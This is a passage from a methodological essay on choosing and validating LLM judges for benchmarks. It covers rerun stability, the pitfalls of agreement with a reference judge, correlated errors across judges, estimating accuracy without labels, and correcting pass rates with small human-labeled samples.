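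A rerun test can rule out a judge before anyone labels an item, because instability limits accuracy. By the formula in the previous section, two runs of a pass-or-fail judge must agree at least 82% of the time for the judge to be 90% accurate, and 90.5% of the time for it to be 95% accurate. Under its two least stable prompts, Kimi K2.5's three runs all agreed on 72.4% of L2-Bench criteria. Any two runs therefore agreed on about 81.6%, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 90%, while Sonnet 4.6 reached 90.2%. If the five tasks in the stability test were typical, Edgell and colleagues could have dropped those two Kimi configurations without collecting any labels for them.

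Self-consistency deserves less weight once a developer has labels, because the accuracy of a single run already includes errors from changed verdicts. Scoring stability separately counts those errors twice. *LifeSearch*, for example, chose its judge mainly by accuracy. Developers without labels sometimes choose the judge that agrees most with another model, but this favors judges that share that model's mistakes.

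Stability is valuable in itself when each verdict has consequences, as in a release gate or a grade that a student can appeal. It matters less for L2-Bench, which averages results over 1,000 tasks, and works best there as a tiebreaker between judges whose accuracy is too close to separate. Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek were that close, but the difference in their stability was also too small to be sure of. Sonnet was a reasonable choice, as DeepSeek would have been. Adding a few hundred criteria to the rerun test might have separated them at little cost.

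Cost is a good way to choose between equally accurate judges when many verdicts are needed, as in PRBench, but it is a poor guide to accuracy. In Norman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o cost about four times as much per input token as Kimi K2.5, yet its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.309, compared with 0.720 for Kimi. If a cheaper judge is accurate enough, the savings can pay for more human labels.

A judge's leniency should come before its stability and cost when one kind of error does much more harm than the other. MagicSchool's analysts were losing time to false alarms, so its rule favors passing a response when the runs disagree. Edgell and colleagues instead want above all to catch poor responses, because a person can correct a wrong fail, while a wrong pass may expose learners to bad material.

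Their published figures suggest that the chosen judge is weaker on this point than its overall accuracy implies. The recall they report for Sonnet 4.6, 0.938, appears to be the share of met criteria that it recognized, not the share of unmet criteria that it caught. Its accuracy, precision and recall imply that raters marked about 75 of the 326 criteria as unmet. Sonnet wrongly passed about 16 of those and DeepSeek about 14, errors that the rerun test could not have revealed.

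## What goes wrong when one judge is the standard for the others?

Developers make one judge the standard in two ways. A team without human labels may compare candidate judges with a stronger model, the reference judge, and pick the candidate that matches its verdicts most often. Mistakes by the reference judge can lead the team to pick the wrong candidate. A benchmark may also use a single judge to score every model, in which case that judge's mistakes distort the published scores and sometimes the ranking.

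### What agreement with a reference judge measures

Suppose a reference judge gives the correct pass-or-fail verdict with probability r, and a candidate does so with probability c. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent:

agreement = rc + (1 − r)(1 − c)

If the reference judge is 85% accurate (r = 0.85), a perfect candidate scores only 85%, because it disagrees with the reference on every item the reference gets wrong. A copy of the reference scores 100% despite making the same errors.

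Most real candidates fall between these extremes because they share some of the reference's errors. If ρ is the correlation between the two judges' errors, the formula gains the term 2ρ√(r(1 − r)c(1 − c)). The table uses ρ = 0.56, the average that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found among leading GPT, Claude and Grok judges.

| Candidate's errors | Candidate's accuracy | Agreement with an 85%-accurate reference |
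|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85.0% |
| Independent of the reference's | 90% | 78.0% |
| Independent of the reference's | 85% | 74.5% |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 85% | 88.8% |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 75% | 84.8% |
| Identical to the reference's | 85% | 100% |

A candidate that is wrong on a quarter of the items scores almost the same as a perfect one. If a candidate's errors are independent of the reference's, it can't agree with the reference more often than the reference is right, so higher agreement is a sign of shared errors. But a developer without labels doesn't know how often the reference is right, so they can't tell when a candidate's agreement is too high.

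The reference may also give different verdicts on the same item, for example because of sampling or rounding. If it randomly departs from its usual verdict 5% of the time, a candidate that matches its usual verdicts on 90% of items will score about 86% (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05). The score also changes whenever the developer repeats the comparison, which can hide a small difference between candidates. Storing one set of reference verdicts stops the reference from varying but makes that run's chance errors part of the standard, so storing a majority vote over several runs is better.

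### Two candidates with the same score

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) used a reference judge to choose judges for a benchmark of AI assistants with memory. The benchmark tests whether an assistant leaves out critical facts because of something it has saved about the user, such as a preference for short answers. In one case, a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain. The assistant replied "Under an eave or awning" and did not mention carbon monoxide.

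Before the main experiment, Cahyono had candidate judges decide whether 80 critical items were present in 40 archived answers, and compared their verdicts with those of GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8 Flash each agreed with Terra on 91% of the items. In repeats, agreement ranged from 88% to 95%, or about 70 to 76 items. The choice of items adds uncertainty. Even if the items were independent, the 95% interval around 91% would run from about 83% to 96%.

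Luna and Qwen could get equal scores and still give different verdicts. Each differed from Terra on about seven of the 80 items, so their disagreement with each other could range from zero items, if those were the same seven, to about 14 (18%), if none overlapped. In the main experiment, they disagreed on 18% of 39,195 critical items, with a kappa of 0.63. That matches the maximum from the check, although the limit does not strictly apply because the main experiment used different answers.

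Most of the disagreement came from a difference in strictness. For every assistant tested, Luna marked fewer items as present than Qwen did, by 12 to 20 percentage points. The judges disagreed on only 18% of items overall, so Luna must have been the stricter one in the great majority of those cases. An agreement rate alone doesn't show this, because it measures how often a judge differs from the reference but not in which direction.

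Cahyono used both judges and counted an item as missing only if both marked it absent. An omission counted as "silent" only if neither judge saw any sign that the answer had left something out. This rule was especially important because the judges agreed on such signs 81% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.25. Like MagicSchool's rule that a response fails only if every run fails it, this approach reduces false alarms but can miss real omissions, and it doesn't help when both judges make the same mistake.

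Cahyono acknowledges that the paper doesn't report how often the judges agreed with people, so the 91% doesn't directly measure accuracy. Terra had also checked the benchmark's scenarios and lists of critical facts. If Terra was wrong about a topic, the same error could have affected both the answer key and the choice of judges.

### Evidence that judges share errors

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On all seven sets of material with ordered ratings, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The table shows quadratic-weighted kappa, which counts large differences in rating more heavily than small ones.

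| Material | Agreement among judges | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Language learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Single turns in a dialogue (FED-Turn) | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Whole dialogues (FED-Dialogue) | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Assistants' replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Replies about a topic (USR-TC) | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Replies in character (USR-PC) | 0.61 | 0.50 |

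On HelpSteer2, a developer who used one of these judges to test the others would, on average, have found about twice as much agreement as a developer who compared them with people.

The researchers also took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each set, 84 in all. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the expected rate would have been 50.3%. That baseline accounts for the models' general harshness because it uses the rate at which each model gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and label.

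Some of these "errors" may be faults in the labels. Where several people rated each item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. On the essays, 36.3% of the human labels were in the top two levels, but no judge in Jev's group put more than 4.2% of its ratings there. The study can't distinguish these explanations from the possibility that the models learned the same mistakes. Whichever explanation is right, agreement among the judges is a poor substitute for agreement with people.

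Choosing a reference from another company doesn't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. They were 91–93% accurate, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across the six leading models in the study, errors correlated about as strongly between models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). If a reference and a candidate are both 92% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, they agree 93.5% of the time. A perfect candidate would agree with that reference only 92% of the time, so a developer choosing by agreement would pick the imperfect one.

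A panel of judges makes a better reference than a single judge only if its members' errors differ enough. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of the 100 people who judged that question. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, though fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. On a second set of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points.

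Kohli deliberately included many questions that divide people, so a panel would probably make fewer errors on clear criteria. But when the models compared pairs of chatbot answers, the nine votes also carried only as much information as two independent votes.

### Scores from a single judge

When a benchmark changes its judge, the scores can change even if the answers stay the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* calls this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". The scores may change because the new judge is more accurate, has different biases, or does better on one kind of material, or because the software reads its output differently. In the paper's debate experiment, the software counted unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for answer A, and the researchers did not record how often this happened. Debate appeared to raise accuracy by up to 32 points, but they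 can't say how much of that gain was real.

The paper's results also show that no single judge is the best standard for every benchmark. GLM-5.1 was the most accurate on LLMBar (90.0%), MiniMax M2.7 on PandaLM (85.7%) and mimo-v2-pro on a sample from Chatbot Arena (74.2%). The largest Qwen 3 judge was much more accurate than the smallest on LLMBar (67.8% compared with 46.3%), but about as accurate on PandaLM (76.9% compared with 77.9%). A newer or larger judge can therefore change a benchmark's scores without making them more accurate.

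*ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers a more reassuring example. The benchmark tests AI shopping assistants, and one of its scores is the average share of a user's requirements that the recommended products meet. The researchers had three judges score the same three models.

| Model tested | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | DeepSeek V3.2 as judge | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.3% | 41.1% | 54.2% |
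| GPT-5 | 48.7% | 36.6% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 46.1% | 34.1% | 48.3% |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order, but each model's score varied by 13 to 14 points depending on the judge. With a pass mark of 45%, every model would pass under Gemini or GPT-5, and none would pass under DeepSeek. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the scores, but it is still uncertain. Under the GPT-5 judge, second and third place are 1.3 points apart, while DeepSeek's score has a standard deviation of 3.2 points across five runs. The comparison also covers only three of the models on the leaderboard.

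Tou and colleagues used Gemini as their main judge because it agreed with people most often, at 75.6%, compared with 73% for GPT-5 and 68% for DeepSeek. Rankings can change when the judge changes, as L2-Bench's cross-family check showed.

### Favoritism toward a judge's own family

A benchmark's judge may also favor models from its own family. Comparing scores directly can't reveal this, because the family's model may really be better. A developer can instead compare the gap between two models' scores under the related judge with the gap under an unrelated judge.

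Recent studies that checked whether judges favor their own or related models found little favoritism. In *ShoppingComp*, Gemini's lead over GPT-5 was smallest when Gemini was the judge. In *Remembered as Brief*, GPT-5.6 Luna was stricter than Qwen with every model, and the difference was largest for GPT-6 Luna, a related model. These checks can miss small effects, and *ShoppingComp* cites earlier work in which models did favor their own outputs. Leaving out judges related to the models being tested is an easy precaution when enough others are available.

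### Comparison with several judges

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) used two references instead of one. The researchers were building an AI coach for dental hygiene students and wanted a judge that could run on their own computers. They used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as references and took the agreement between the two as the baseline. A local judge passed on a measure if its agreement with the references was not clearly below that baseline, and it had to pass on at least four of seven measures.

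Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B passed on six measures, and Granite 4.2 30B passed on one. DeShong and colleagues chose Qwen because its scores were closest to those of the references. They set the four-measure cutoff after seeing the results, but any cutoff from two to six would have led to the same decisions.

This method assumes that the references' agreement with each other is a reasonable target. On safety, their rank correlation was only 0.34, so a local judge could pass while agreeing with them only weakly. A judge can also pass more easily when the test has less data. Gemma's correlation on relevance was 0.16 below the baseline, but Gemma passed because the 95% interval for the difference just included zero, and a smaller test would have produced a wider interval. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that passing does not show that two judges are equivalent.

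Five judges checked 400 responses for invented facts. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 121, including 39 that no other judge flagged. The others each had between two and 15 such lone flags. Sol may have been wrong about its 39, or it may have found errors that the rest missed. If it was right, a selection rule based on agreement would penalize the judge best at finding invented facts. DeShong and colleagues plan to include the lone flags in an expert review but have not yet carried it out.

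Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the reference answers that all five judges used to score correctness and completeness, and no expert had checked them. Some of the judges' agreement may therefore come from relying on the same answers.

One part of the procedure provided something close to a correct label. One coaching model produced 35 responses that hit the length limit, and nearly all of them ended in repeated, unrelated or made-up text. A good judge should mark these down, but Granite scored them the same as the complete responses on correctness, and Sol scored them slightly higher than the complete responses on completeness. Any developer can create a few obviously bad answers like these and check that a judge gives them lower scores.

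### Estimating accuracy without labels

With three or more judges, it is possible to estimate each one's accuracy from their agreement alone. The formula for independent errors can be rewritten as 2a − 1 = (2r − 1)(2c − 1), where a is the agreement between two judges. Three judges give three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies. The accuracy of judge 1, c₁, then follows from:

(2c₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

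If three judges make independent errors, all do better than chance, and every pair agrees 68% of the time, each judge must be 80% accurate. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.56, judges that are 80% accurate will agree about 86% of the time, and the same calculation will put their accuracy at 92%.

The Dawid–Skene model, a standard method from 1979, extends this idea by estimating separate error rates for each kind of verdict. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains that the model also assumes judges err independently once the correct label is fixed. Kohli tried this model and another that weighted judges by their accuracy. The two models closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's real accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have reached.

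*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) offers a model for repeated judgments that can estimate error rates without labels under certain conditions. The paper acknowledges that this approach depends more on correct assumptions about how judges err than methods that use a labeled random sample do.

*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates judges' reliability from their comparisons of answers. In its model, each answer i has an unknown quality sᵢ, and judge k prefers answer i to answer j with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ)). A judge with a small σₖ responds sharply to differences in quality. The method finds the qualities and σ values that best fit all the judges' preferences, and judges with a small σ have more influence on the final ranking.

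The researchers tested eight small open models on SummEval summaries. A judge's estimated reliability (1/σ) had a correlation of 0.72 with its agreement with human rankings and 0.90 with its logical consistency. A judge is inconsistent in this sense if it prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The method therefore mainly detects judges that contradict themselves, which is useful for finding the weak ones. The final ranking's correlation with human scores rose only slightly, from 0.494 to 0.505. The method also needs the probabilities behind each verdict, which many commercial models do not provide.

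Qian and colleagues acknowledge the method's main limitation. If most of the judges consistently prefer longer answers, the method can't distinguish that biased majority from a correct minority.

### When unlabeled verdicts can rank models

A benchmark can rank models correctly even when its judge makes many errors. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves that one judge is enough for this when verdicts are pass-or-fail, provided that the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones and has the same error rates for every model it grades.

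Suppose the judge passes good answers with probability t and bad ones with probability f. A model whose share of good answers is q will have a pass rate of f + q(t − f), which rises with q as long as t is greater than f. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, a model with 70% good answers scores 72%, and one with 60% scores 66%. The ranking is right, but both scores are too high and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. But if the judge passes half of the weaker model's bad answers, perhaps because they sound confident, that model scores 74% and ranks first.

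*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that this condition can fail for AI agents, because a judge's error rates can depend on the records of the agents' work. So developers can't assume that error rates measured on one agent apply to another.

With three or more score levels, it can be impossible to tell from a judge's scores which model is better, even if its error rates are the same for every model and the benchmark has unlimited data. Suppose the judge gives 1 (poor) to 30% of model A's answers, 2 to 40% and 3 (excellent) to 30%, and gives 2 to all of model B's answers. Two different patterns of error could produce these scores. If the judge marks half of all excellent answers down to 2 and makes no other errors, A's true average is 2.3 and B's is 2, so A is better. If it instead marks half of all poor answers up to 2, A's true average is 1.7 and B's is still 2, so B is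 better.

Vossler and colleagues also cover judges that treat their own answers differently from other models' answers. The ranking can still be recovered from pass-or-fail verdicts if there are at least two judges and four models, and each judge's error rates are the same for all the other models. When the researchers gradually relaxed the assumption of equal error rates, the rankings on GPQA, MT-Bench and SummEval hardly changed, with correlations to the original rankings above 0.95. On MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the correlation fell as low as 0.77.

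Ordinary rankings don't show this uncertainty. On GPQA, a single judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with the true one, but its ranges included the true position of only 13% of the models. The researchers' own method, which allows for unknown judge errors, gave wider ranges that included the true position of 89%. This kind of analysis shows which rankings are fragile, but it still relies on assumptions about how good the judges are.

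### What a small labeled set adds

Human labels let a developer measure the judge's error rates instead of assuming them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the pass rate from an imperfect judge is generally a biased estimate of a model's true accuracy. Rearranging the formula above gives the true rate, q = (p − f) / (t − f), where p is the observed pass rate. With f = 0.3 and t = 0.9, an observed pass rate of 72% corresponds to a true rate of 70%. The labels should come from a random sample of each model's answers, since t and f may differ between models.

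Combining these labels with the judge's verdicts can make the estimate more precise, but only up to a limit. If a person labels 200 answers from a model whose true rate is 70%, the 95% interval is about ±6.4 points. Adding this judge's verdicts on thousands of other answers could narrow it to about ±5 points, which would take 320 labels without the judge. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that no such method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades.

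Choosing between two pass-or-fail judges can take fewer labels if a person checks only the items on which they disagree, because the judges are equally accurate on the rest. Luna and Qwen disagreed on 18% of Cahyono's items. If a person checked 100 of those items and sided with Luna on 60, Luna would be about 3.6 percentage points more accurate overall (18% × (0.60 − 0.40)), with a 95% interval from about 0 to 7 points.

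A person also has to check some items on which the judges agree, because errors the judges share appear only there. If Luna and Qwen were wrong on 5 of every 100 items on which they agree, they would both be wrong on about 4% of all items.
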